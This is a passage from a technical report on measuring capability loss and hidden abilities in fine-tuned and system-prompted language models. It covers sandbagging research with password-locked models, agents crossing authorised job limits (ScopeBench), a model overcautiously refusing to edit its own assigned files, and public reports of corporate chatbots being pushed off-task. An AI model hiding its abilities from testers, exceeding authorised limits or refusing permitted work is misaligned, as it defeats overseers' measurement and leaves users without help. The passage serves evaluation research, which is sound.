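Goedel-Prover-V2 writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Its developers started with Qwen3-32B, a general open model, and applied supervised fine-tuning on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples, then reinforcement learning on Lean problems. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined how this training affected the model's ability to use tools. The main off-task test was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which gives a model descriptions of functions, such as one that looks up the weather,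 and checks whether the model writes a correct call.

They then fine-tuned the prover on transcripts in which a model searches a library of Lean theorems and uses what it finds in a proof. None of the transcripts involved the everyday tools in BFCL. The table gives results for the version of the prover from before reinforcement learning. BFCL has two sets of function-calling tasks, "non-live" and "live", and a separate set in which none of the available functions fits the request.

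| Model | Correct calls, non-live (%) | Correct calls, live (%) | Makes no call when no function fits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (parent) | 89.4 | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 4.6 | 6.1 | 95.8 |
| After 100 Lean transcripts | 83.8 | 72.9 | 21.7 |
| After 1,000 | 83.5 | 72.9 | 36.3 |
| After 18,000 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 49.2 |

With 100 transcripts, the recovered share was 93 percent on the non-live tasks and 88 percent on the live ones. The final version of the prover, after reinforcement learning, started higher on the non-live tasks, at 18.1 percent, and reached 85.8 percent, a recovered share of 95 percent. The further training did little harm to theorem proving. The share of problems that the earlier version solved within 32 tries fell from 84.0 to 82.0 percent on one Lean test and rose from 21.5 to 25.8 percent on another, where searching for theorems helped more.

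The last column of the table covers requests that no function fits. A model that never calls a tool makes no mistakes on these, which probably explains why the prover scored higher there than its parent. After training on 100 transcripts, the prover called a tool on nearly four in five of these requests. Averaging the first and last columns gives 84.7 percent for the parent, 50.2 for the prover and 52.8 after the training, a recovered share of only 7 percent. So the training brought back the ability to write a correct call but hardly any of the judgement about when to make one. Chung and colleagues think this is probably because every transcript showed a case where using the tool was right.

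The prover went through the 100 transcripts 128 times, the 1,000 transcripts 32 times and the 18,000 once, which kept the total amount of training roughly similar. The nearly flat scores therefore show that a greater variety of examples added little, but they don't show how few training steps would have been enough. Chung and colleagues also picked the 100 transcripts from the full set, favouring varied searches and repeated tool use, so a random 100 might have been less effective.

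### Telling recovery from teaching

Training can raise a score by restoring access to an old ability or by teaching a new one, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. Chung and colleagues argue that training restored access to an old ability. Their best evidence is that the training data came from another domain, since searching for Lean theorems can't teach a model which arguments a weather function takes.

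Training on the Lean transcripts can, however, teach the general pattern of a tool call. Chung and colleagues describe the training calls as XML-style and the BFCL calls as JSON, two common ways of laying out structured data. But the instructions they print for the Lean transcripts specify a JSON object, containing the function's name and arguments, inside XML tags, so the two formats are more alike than the description suggests. Qwen3-32B, the model from which the prover was built, also generated the tool-using part of the transcripts, so the prover was trained on examples of the ability it appeared to have lost.

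Their other two arguments are weaker. They expect that if the training had erased tool use, recovery would grow in proportion to the data. But a model learning a simple format for the first time might also improve quickly and then level off. They also blended the weights of the prover and its parent in different proportions, and report that the blends mention tools long before they can use them. Because every blend contains some of the parent's weights, the mentions may come from the parent.

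Suppressed ability is still the more plausible explanation. After training on 100 transcripts, the earlier version scored 81.5 percent on tasks that required choosing among several functions and making more than one call, which is a lot to learn from transcripts of theorem searches. A stronger check would be to train a model that had never been able to call tools on the same transcripts, but Chung and colleagues trained only two versions of the prover, both descended from Qwen3-32B.

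In the chemistry example, the control would be a model of similar size that has never learned any chemistry. The scores that follow are invented.

| Chemistry examples used in training | 0 | 10 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract assistant (%) | 30 | 48 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| Control model (%) | 27 | 27 | 29 | 36 | 58 |

With 50 examples, the assistant gains 30 points and the control gains 2, so new learning can explain very little of the assistant's improvement. With 1,000 examples, the gains are 38 and 31 points, so most of the assistant's improvement could be new learning. The speed of improvement is also informative, since the assistant passes 55 percent with at most 50 examples, while the control needs between 200 and 1,000.

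A good control is hard to find because nearly every large language model knows some chemistry. A smaller or older model may know less, but it may also learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to chemistry, and testers would then overestimate how much of the specialist's gain is recovery. Training a new model on data without chemistry would avoid this problem, but few testers could afford it.

### Facts that no training example contains

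Isolated facts allow a much cleaner test. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment on invented people, described in the previous section, one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. Retraining on half of the old questions could therefore teach the model the form of the answers to the other half, but not the answers themselves.

They repeated this retraining at many points while the model was learning about new people. Even when the ordinary score on old questions had just collapsed, the score after retraining stayed close to 100 percent. By the end, the ordinary score was about 20 percent and the score after retraining was 96 percent. If the original score was 100 percent, retraining recovered (96 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 95 percent, of the loss. The true share may be a little higher, because they checked only the first token of each answer for the ordinary score but required the whole answer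 to match after retraining.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They describe performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the model's ability to apply its knowledge to a particular task. On their account, the new training disrupted the alignment but left nearly all of the knowledge in place.

The split-half design doesn't work for skills, because training a specialist on half of a set of long-addition problems also teaches it to do the other half. It doesn't work for tendencies either, as another experiment by Zheng and colleagues illustrates. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat, an early chat model from Meta, on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its score on a safety test from 100 percent to 0. Training on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99. Zheng and colleagues count this as spurious forgetting, and they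 may be right, but ten examples may also be enough to teach the habit of refusing afresh, since ten were enough to remove it.

Restoring an ability without using any examples of it also rules out the possibility that the model was taught it again. Palit and colleagues compared a language model's weights before and after training on new facts, and removed a single direction from each weight change. This restored recall of old facts, and because the edit contained no facts, it could not have taught them. The edit reverses only the shift that all the old facts share, not the slower loss of individual facts. A recovered share below 100 percent may therefore mean that the training examples were inadequate, or that part of the knowledge is gone.

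### Models with a known hidden ability

To find out how often short training misses an ability, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The score with the password shows what the model can do. The researchers then trained the locked models without the password and measured how much of that score the models regained.

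Training on a single correct worked solution often restored most of the hidden performance on programming and mathematics problems. MMLU needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries less information than a full solution. With lower-quality examples from a weaker model, the locked models improved but often stayed well below the scores they reached with the password, regardless of the number of examples.

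Greenblatt and colleagues also tested training data from other domains. Training on one group of MMLU subjects usually restored performance on the others, even when each group had its own password, but training on material outside the locked domains restored much less. Recovery after training on another domain is therefore good evidence that the ability was already there, while failure is only weak evidence that it is gone, since the right examples might still have restored it.

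In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite error, finding a hidden ability where there is none. Sandbagging means hiding one's abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two locked and three harmless, and a second team had to tell them apart. The second team classified only one of the five correctly before it could train the models, and only two with training.

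Training on one correct demonstration restored the full hidden performance of both locked models, although the researchers confirmed this for one of them only after the game. It also improved models with no hidden ability. One of these gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. An ordinary Llama model used as a reference gained 10 points on a reasoning test, and gained the same amount when trained on a programming demonstration instead. Most models rose to near 100 percent at tic-tac-toe, where their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

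Training can raise a locked model's score by much more than the password does. On a computer-security task, the password raised one model's score by 13 points, and training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. If the password score is the model's true ability, the recovered share is roughly 270 percent. The extra 22 points may be new learning, or an ability that neither the ordinary prompt nor the password brought out. In either case, a tester without the password would have greatly overestimated how much the model was hiding. Taylor and colleagues also reported the best result from many passes through the demonstration, which tends to inflate the gain, just as picking the best of several prompts does.

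Tests on locked models probably overstate how well short training works on ordinary specialists. In the locking method that Greenblatt and colleagues used, half of the training consists of good answers that follow the password, which helps maintain the ability even as the model is trained not to show it without the password. Training a contract assistant only on law does nothing similar to maintain its ability in chemistry. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that abilities hidden for natural reasons may be less prominent in the model and harder to bring out. In a small artificial task, they also found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning.

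### When training finds less than a prompt

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several ways of recovering deliberately hidden abilities and recommended fine-tuning. Adding a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity had failed. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) instead set selected parts of the activity to the values they have when the model answers honestly. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94 to 101 percent of the gap between the locked and unlocked scores, matching fine-tuning.

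A random adjustment recovered nothing, and the successful one contains no information about individual questions, so it is unlikely to have taught the model the answers. It recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent of the gap on three of the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose makers had added a second kind of training to make the hidden ability harder to reach. The method also requires a sample of the model's internal activity while it is performing well, which a tester may be unable to get from a specialized model that always fails.

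*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which fine-tuning did much worse than a prompt. The models tested were versions of Mistral, a small open model, from *The Elicitation Game*. The figures below are accuracies, not recovered shares.

| Model | Five examples in the prompt (%) | LoRA training (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
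|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, from raw Mistral | 57.8 | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Password-locked, from instruction-tuned Mistral | 51.4 | 21.5 | 17.8 |
| Circuit-broken, from raw Mistral | 26.8 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
| Circuit-broken, from instruction-tuned Mistral | 28.1 | 34.0 | 29.4 |

The first model scored almost 19 points higher with five examples in the prompt than after LoRA training. But the circuit-broken model made from the same parent scored about twice as high after training as with the five examples. A tester who used only one method would have badly underestimated one of the two models.

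The weak results for training may be partly due to using few training examples. In the paper's main comparison, which was on other models, fine-tuning used only four demonstrations, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the performance on multiple-choice questions. Results also varied between runs. The LoRA figure of 39.2 percent is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a single run could have scored below 30 or above 50. More examples might have closed the gap, but a tester working on a real specialist model has no password score to show that the training has fallen short.

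Charnock and colleagues expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper bound. That is reasonable as a general rule, but these results show that the bound is not guaranteed. Testers should use both prompting and training, repeat each training run several times, and take the best method's score on questions they did not use to choose it.

### Reporting an ability that did not come back

If none of this works and the contract assistant stays near the guessing level in chemistry, adding training data is useful only up to roughly the point where the control model begins to learn the subject. In the earlier table, the control had reached 58 percent by 1,000 examples, so success with that many examples would no longer show that the assistant had kept any chemistry.

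The tester can then report a negative result like this: "We did not find chemistry ability in the assistant. It scored 28 percent on 1,000 four-option questions (95 percent interval 25 to 31), both with five worked examples in the prompt and after LoRA training for three passes on 200 chemistry examples (average of three runs). The parent model scored 70 percent." If someone later recovers the ability with 500 examples, that won't contradict the report, because it states how much training the tester tried.

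A negative result can show at most that the ability was not found at the budget tested. Showing that the ability is gone would require ruling out every prompt and every small training run that anyone might try, and Niyigaba and colleagues' results show how much the choice among even a few of them can matter.

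## Measuring a specialist made only by a system prompt

A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a banking assistant made only by a prompt can't have lost any of the parent model's abilities. With the prompt removed, it is the parent model, and any losses or gains in a question-by-question comparison of the two would be noise between runs.

A tester has to measure how much of the parent model's ability users can still reach through the service. Of the three levels of testing, only the service test gives new information, because the parent's own results already cover the bare model and further training has nothing to restore.

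### Two assistants that answered off-task requests

In March 2026, developers found that Pepper, the ordering assistant of the restaurant chain Chipotle, would answer complex coding questions and write new Python code. Wright's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026) reports that two developers later built their own software on top of Pepper, and that Chipotle then changed the service to stop this. The original evidence came from users, and CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) traces the story to a LinkedIn post by the head of Docket, which sells tools for testing such assistants.

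The evidence on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, is more mixed. In March 2026 a user posted an exchange in which Rufus worked out a robotics formula, correctly according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken*. In the outlet's own trial, Rufus compared two processor designs, started but did not finish an answer about the AI industry, and otherwise failed. Punto Informatico's *L'assistente AI di Amazon va oltre lo shopping* describes a second trial, in which Rufus answered the processor question, added links to laptops, and declined a question about the AI industry. Amazon lists product comparisons among Rufus's uses, so the processor question was arguably in-domain. The robotics answer was out of domain, but the evidence for it is one user's post.

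Other services have behaved similarly. A reporter for The Information, a technology news site, asked the chatbot on the website of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people. It recommended two to three bottles.

These reports show that the services answered some off-task requests, but not how often. It is also unclear whether any of the services was made by a system prompt alone. Amazon describes Rufus as trained on its product catalogue and has not confirmed which model it used. Amazon has since retired Rufus and given its role to Alexa (The Daily Upside, *Amazon Retires Shopping Chatbot Rufus, Handing Role to Alexa Instead*), so nobody can repeat the Rufus trials under the same conditions.

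### How often a prompt stops off-topic questions

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested specialists made only by a system prompt under controlled conditions. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including ones for bank customers, travel bookings and patients preparing for medical visits. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do, and gives a standard reply for everything else. The banking prompt, for example, allows questions about balances, card activation and general banking, and requires the model to refuse all off-topic requests.

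Every assistant then received the same 3,351 short questions from MMLU. A language model also reworded each question to look like an ordinary request within that assistant's job. A second model judged that 98.6 percent of the reworded versions kept the original content. Lei and colleagues tested open models in English, Chinese and Hindi, but closed ones such as GPT-5 only in English. To check that each assistant still did its job, they also used ChatGPT to write 50 questions about its domain, which three annotators verified.

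These are some of the English results, averaged over the 21 assistants:

| Model | In-domain questions accepted (%) | Direct off-topic questions refused (%) | Reworded off-topic questions refused (%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
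| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |

All the models had the same prompts, so the differences come from how well each model follows them. Llama-3.3 answered almost a third of the direct questions and nearly all of the reworded ones. Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95 percent of both kinds. A tester who knows only that a service has a strict system prompt therefore knows little about what it will answer.

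In Chinese and Hindi, Llama-3.3 refused fewer direct questions (about 55 percent in each language) but more reworded ones (8 percent in Chinese and 20 percent in Hindi). Qwen-3 235B also refused more reworded questions in those languages (40 percent in Chinese and 62 percent in Hindi). Lei and colleagues reworded the questions in English and then translated them, which may have made the rewording less convincing.

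The questions are a limited measure of an off-task footprint. They are short and factual, so they don't test programming, which is what Pepper's users wanted. Lei and colleagues had a small model check that each question was off-topic for one randomly chosen assistant, then used the question for all 21. A question on clinical knowledge could therefore pass the check against the banking assistant and also count as off-topic for the medical one, where it is at best near off-task.

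An average over 21 assistants can also be a poor guide to any one of them, so the tester has to test the actual service. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.3 acting as a human-resources assistant refused 68.9 percent of reworded questions, although its average across the 21 assistants was 4.2 percent. If the conditions were the same as in the main test, the other 20 must have averaged about 1 percent.

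In the same experiment, refusals depended on what came earlier in the conversation. Once the human-resources assistant had answered one reworded question, it refused only 2.8 percent of the reworded questions that followed. Testers should therefore start a new conversation for each question, and test longer conversations separately.

A service that refuses all 100 off-topic questions in a test may still answer up to about 3 percent of such questions, because a service that answers at that rate has about a 5 percent chance of refusing 100 in a row (0.97^100).

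### What the combined score hides

Lei and colleagues call the combined score "operational safety". It is the harmonic mean of the share of in-domain questions accepted, A, and the average of the two refusal rates, R:

score = 2 × A × R / (A + R)

For Llama-3.3, R is (69.73 + 4.21)/2, or 36.97, and the score is 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97), or 53.9. The score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An assistant that accepted every request, on-topic or not, would therefore score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50.

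That makes sense for a company choosing a model, but it can give very different services the same score. Mistral 24B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both score about 80. Mistral refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Flash-Lite accepted nearly all of those, but it also answered 63 percent of the reworded off-topic ones. Averaging also obscures the difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rates, which were 8 percent on direct questions and 78 percent on reworded ones, for an average of 43 percent.

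Some of the published scores don't match the formula. For Gemma-3 27B in Chinese, the main results list 22.3, but applying the formula to the acceptance and refusal rates beside it gives about 45. To measure an off-task footprint, the tester should use the two refusal rates and leave out the combined score, because it includes in-domain acceptance, which doesn't measure what the service can do outside its task.

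### Models released in 2026

*OffTopicEval* was revised in 2026, but its newest models date from 2025, and comparable figures for later models are hard to find. The closest are in *ScopeBench* (2026), which tested whether eight models working as agents stayed within the authorised limits of a job when crossing them would help reach the goal. The models stayed within the limits in 34.4 to 86.7 percent of runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6, though its capability score was only 10 points higher, and the most capable models differed widely in how often they stayed within the limits.

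These figures can't substitute for refusal rates, because keeping to an authorised job is a different problem from declining a chemistry question. But they are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will also follow its system prompt better.

### Usable off-task ability

A service that answers an off-task question may answer it wrongly, so a low refusal rate doesn't show that users can get anything useful. A better measure is

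usable off-task ability = share of requests answered × accuracy when answered

Llama-3.3 answered 30.3 percent of the direct questions and 95.8 percent of the reworded ones. If 80 percent of its answers were correct in both cases, its usable ability, meaning the share of all questions it answers correctly, would be 24 percent for direct questions (0.303 × 0.80) and 77 percent for reworded ones (0.958 × 0.80).

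Using the same accuracy for both is too generous to the reworded questions. Lei and colleagues also compared five models' accuracy on the original MMLU questions with their accuracy on versions reworded for the banking assistant. Rewording lowered it by 12 to 14 points, and Llama-3.3's fell from 83.5 to 71.3 percent. Combining these figures with the average refusal rates gives rough estimates for all five:

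| Model | Accuracy, original questions (%) | Accuracy, reworded questions (%) | Usable ability, direct (%) | Usable ability, reworded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 83.5 | 71.3 | 25 | 68 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 85.3 | 70.9 | 15 | 54 |
| Phi-4 15B | 81.8 | 68.8 | 13 | 50 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.4 | 67.4 | 5 | 55 |
| Mistral 24B | 80.8 | 68.2 | 0.1 | 16 |

The five models have similar accuracy on the original questions, but users of these assistants would get correct answers at very different rates. The estimates are rough because the accuracy figures come from versions of one assistant and the refusal rates come from 21 assistants. Lei and colleagues also don't say whether the banking prompt was in place when they measured accuracy. A tester who has the responses can avoid both problems by dividing the number of correct answers by the number of requests.

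Some of those correct answers will be lucky guesses. Adjusting for guessing among four options, in the same way as for retention, lowers Llama-3.3's usable ability to about 24 percent for direct questions and 59 percent for reworded ones.

### Telling refusal from inability

Two services can have the same usable ability but differ in how often they answer and how accurate their answers are. If one answers 90 percent of chemistry questions and gets 30 percent of those right, and another answers 30 percent and gets 90 percent of those right, both have a usable ability of 27 percent. Removing the prompt would probably raise the second to near 90 percent, but could barely help the first unless the prompt was also lowering its accuracy. The tester should therefore report the share answered and the accuracy as well as their product.

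The wording of a refusal isn't a reliable guide to its cause. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents doing research tasks, found in preliminary tests that Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its assigned files for untrusted code and refused to change them. A score from those runs would have reflected the mistake more than the model's research ability. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the files were its own.

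The best check is to send the same questions to the parent model without the system prompt. If the parent model gets 85 percent of them right and the service refuses them all, the prompt or another part of the service is causing the refusals. An outsider can run this check only if the company says which model it uses and that model is available elsewhere.

### How the prompt changes the answers themselves

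A system prompt can also make the answers worse. *Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving a model a role, such as a world-class physics expert. Expert roles did not reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and an expert role from the wrong field sometimes lowered it. The study covered six models and collected 25 answers to each question for every combination of model and prompt, according to Wharton's summary, *Stop Telling AI Who to Be*.

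When someone asks *OffTopicEval*'s banking assistant about chemistry, its assigned role is from the wrong field, so it may answer somewhat less accurately than its parent model. *Principled Personas*, which tested nine models on 27 tasks, found that irrelevant details in a role could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points, though that was the extreme. Neither study tested a full commercial system prompt. If the prompt lowers accuracy on the questions the assistant answers from 80 to 70 percent, users get more wrong answers, but accuracy recovers when the operator removes the prompt.

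### Filters, length limits and tools

Other parts of the service can block an answer that the model would have given. A filter may stop the request or the reply, and a length limit may cut off a calculation before it reaches the result. The effects multiply. Suppose a filter lets through 60 percent of chemistry questions, the model answers half of those, 90 percent of its answers fit within the length limit, and 80 percent of the complete answers are right. Usable ability is then

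0.60 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.216

or about 22 percent. If the blocked questions are no harder than the others, removing the filter would raise this to 36 percent, and removing the prompt and the length limit as well would raise it to 80 percent.

Researchers treat blocked requests differently, which can noticeably change a score. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) ran models on 105 command-line tasks. Anthropic's safety classifier blocked Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 12 of them, and the model returned nothing usable on 3 more. The study left all 15 out of that model's total. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biology prompts, records a block by the provider's filter as a refusal.

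If a model solved 45 of the remaining 90 tasks, it would score 50 percent with the 15 blocked tasks left out and 43 percent with them counted as failures. The lower figure measures what a user of the service gets. The higher one may be closer to the model's own ability, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability in computer security, the subject of most of the blocked tasks. Testers should count blocked requests, empty replies and the model's own refusals separately.

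Tools such as web search can have the opposite effect and raise the service's usable ability on a subject above the bare model's.

### Does only the exposed service matter?

The parent's hidden abilities are arguably irrelevant, because customers can't use abilities the service doesn't expose, and anyone who wants a general chat model can usually get one elsewhere. The argument is a good one for a restaurant chain deciding whether its chatbot will run up a bill by writing code for strangers, and the service test is the one that matters for that decision.

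A test run with the system prompt in place is weaker evidence of what the company could offer next month, because an operator can change or remove a prompt or filter without retraining the model. Lei and colleagues tested shorter and longer versions of their system prompts. Llama-3.3 refused 18 percent of direct off-topic questions with only the first paragraph, 85 percent with the first six, and 71 percent with all eight. Adding a reminder of the system prompt after each user message raised its refusals of reworded questions from 4 to 85 percent and lowered its acceptance of in-domain questions by only about one point. The same reminder cut Gemma-3 27B's in-domain acceptance from 74 to 37 percent.

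None of these changes affected what the models knew about chemistry. An analyst quoted by CX Foundation advises companies to enforce an assistant's scope in the product, not only in the prompt. That may make the service harder to use for other tasks, but the operator can still undo it without changing the weights.

Training the limits into the model doesn't always work either. Lei and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on 2,000 examples, half of them in-domain questions with ordinary answers and half off-topic questions with refusals. After training, Qwen-3 4B refused only 3 percent of direct off-topic questions, down from 60 percent. Gemma-3 27B refused 54 percent, down from 94 percent, although it refused more of the reworded off-topic questions than before. A different training setup might work better.

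Results from testing the service apply only to the version of the prompt and filters that was tested, while results for the parent model remain valid as long as the company uses the same checkpoint.

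## What measurements of fine-tuned specialists have found

Published results for fine-tuned specialists range from almost no off-task loss to drops of more than 75 percentage points. The results vary partly because the models were trained differently and partly because the researchers tested different things.

### Small losses after LoRA fine-tuning

Bashir and colleagues' German-law specialists lost very little. The Gemma 3 12B specialist fell from 71.6 to 71.0 percent on MMLU and gained about 2 to 3 points on each of three sets of ARC science questions. The Llama 3.1 8B specialist lost 1.0 point on MMLU and less than 2 points on any other test. After correcting for guessing, the Gemma specialist kept about 99 percent of its base model's MMLU score and the Llama specialist about 98 percent. Bashir and colleagues ran these tests in the standard harness and reported no attempt to find better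 prompts.

Bashir and colleagues regard Gemma's 0.6-point fall on MMLU as noise, but the benchmark has about 14,000 questions, enough to detect small changes. If the parent and the specialist differed on 5 percent of the questions, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, or a third of the fall. The loss may therefore be real, though it is too small to matter for most purposes.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, used LoRA to train models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They compared two of these specialists with their instruction-tuned parents on five general tests, again in the standard harness. The Llama 3.1 8B specialist scored 1.7 to 4.3 points lower than its parent on four of them: MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The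 Qwen2.5 7B specialist lost 0.7 points on MMLU and 2.5 on TruthfulQA, but gained 3.0 on both HellaSwag and GSM8K.

The fifth test, DROP, asks questions about a paragraph, and many of the answers are names or numbers found in it. Llama's score rose from 33.2 to 58.7 and Qwen's from 15.7 to 61.1. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the training made the models better at finding names. The answer format may also have contributed. DROP's scoring compares the words in the model's answer with those in the correct one, so a full sentence scores lower than the name alone. A specialist trained to copy short pieces of text would then score higher without understanding the paragraph any better.

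The gains on DROP distort the average. Llama's mean score on the five tests rose by 2.9 points, although it got worse at the other four. Without DROP, Llama's mean fell by 2.8 points, while Qwen's rose by 0.7.

However, LoRA doesn't guarantee a small loss of general ability. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate LoRA modules for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 12 datasets, covering classification, question answering, translating sentences into a formal notation, and summarising code. They measured general ability on 15 benchmarks, then tried to restore what the specialists had lost by attaching a small extra network to each.

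In the researchers' main comparison, the extra network raised the average general score of all six specialists, bringing them to 93.4 percent of their parents' average. Before the repair, they must have lost more than 6.6 percent on average. The researchers used labelled general examples to develop the repair method, and these could have taught the extra network something new, so the 93.4 percent doesn't show how much the specialists had kept.

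### Large losses after training on reasoning, code or nutrition

The largest average loss comes from Tang and colleagues, whose work on nutrition specialists appeared in an earlier section. Across 19 pairs of parents and specialists, they report that supervised fine-tuning lowered general scores by 33.2 points on average. Eight of the specialists were popular public models trained on mathematical reasoning, eight were popular public models trained on coding, and three were the researchers' own nutrition models. The average covers these 11 results:

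| Specialists | What the test measured | Parents (%) | Specialists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following checkable instructions | 71.3 | 52.7 |
| Mathematics | Following format rules while solving a problem | 50.1 | 21.3 |
| Mathematics | Using the right language's word for "answer" | 90.6 | 50.2 |
| Coding | Following checkable instructions | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| Coding | Writing exactly three comment lines in a program | 31.5 | 19.1 |
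| Coding | Answering questions about English texts | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| Coding | Answering questions about French texts | 81.0 | 66.2 |
| Coding | Answering questions in a conversation | 95.9 | 62.2 |
| Coding | Planning | 77.0 | 65.9 |
| Nutrition | Replying in the user's language | 77.3 | 1.9 |
| Nutrition | Recognising a request unrelated to food | 98.8 | 22.6 |

The two nutrition results are far larger than the rest. Without them, the average fall is 23.7 points.

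The choice of tests explains part of the contrast with the German-law and name-marking specialists. Seven of the 11 results depend mainly on the form or language of the reply, or on noticing that a request is off-topic. A multiple-choice test such as MMLU, scored from the probabilities of the options, would miss most such changes. But the other four results, for reading, conversation and planning, also fell, by 20.8 points on average, so the tests of form can't account for the whole contrast.

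The amount the models learned in their own domain doesn't explain the contrast either. The mathematics specialists gained 44.7 points on AIME 2024, a difficult school competition. Bashir and colleagues' Gemma model gained almost as much, 39.6 points, on open questions about the German civil code, but lost almost nothing on MMLU.

The difference may come from what the models learned to write. The mathematics models were trained to write long chains of reasoning, and the nutrition models were trained to give an estimate for every input. Either habit could interfere with answering an ordinary question. The coding specialist OCR-Nemotron-1.1-14B lost 73.4 points on the conversation test, which looks more like a failure to treat the questions as conversation than a loss of the ability to read them. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Bashir and colleagues ran the other group's tests, so we can't tell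 from their figures how much of the difference comes from training and how much from testing.

Some specialists described earlier also had large losses. The tool-planning version of Gemma fell by 17 points, and models trained to output document codes fell by 9 points on HellaSwag. Goedel-Prover-V2 fell by 85 points on one set of tool-calling tasks, although training on 100 examples restored most of that loss.

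### CapTrack

*CapTrack* was an attempt to test many kinds of ability and behaviour on the same specialists. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 items, and sorted the results into three groups:

- "CAN" covers competence, including knowledge, reasoning, understanding a supplied text, and whether these hold up when the wording, subject or language changes.
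- "WILL" covers default behaviour, such as willingness to answer, how much relevant information the model includes, and the length and formatting of its replies.
- "HOW" covers execution, such as following instructions, keeping to a format, calling tools, remembering earlier turns, handling long texts and citing sources.

Competence roughly corresponds to capability, and default behaviour to propensity. Execution involves both, because a model may break a format rule either because it can't follow the rule or because it tends not to.

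Thede and colleagues started with seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 80 billion parameters. They specialized each one for law and for medicine by two methods. Instruction fine-tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, used 60,000 examples, half of them from the domain. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers, used 126,000 examples, 40 percent of them from the domain. They kept the training and answer-generation settings the same for all models and averaged the results of three evaluation runs.

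These studies report changes relative to the parent's score, which are easy to mistake for percentage points. A fall of 29.4 percent is a loss of about 24 points if the parent scored 80, but about 12 if it scored 40. Relative change also does not correct for guessing, so it understates losses on multiple-choice tests, as uncorrected retention does.

#### Competence in the legal specialists

After fine-tuning on legal instructions, scores for knowledge and skills fell by 4.3 percent for Llama and 11.3 percent for Gemma but stayed stable for Qwen. The declines were mostly in mathematics and programming. Llama's reasoning score fell by 8.2 percent, and it wrote 13.6 percent fewer reasoning steps. How well the models understood supplied texts and avoided false statements hardly changed in any family.

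Multilingual scores fell the most. Llama's dropped by up to 29.4 percent after instruction fine-tuning, and Qwen's also dropped considerably, while Gemma's were largely unaffected. Even DPO, which did little damage elsewhere, lowered multilingual scores by about 9 percent in the affected models. Some of this decline could reflect a changed habit, such as answering in English, rather than a lost ability, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

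A legal specialist fine-tuned from the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 Next scored 0.4 percent higher than its parent on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 percent higher on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but its multilingual score was 16.4 percent lower. Testing only with MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have missed this loss.

#### Behaviour and execution

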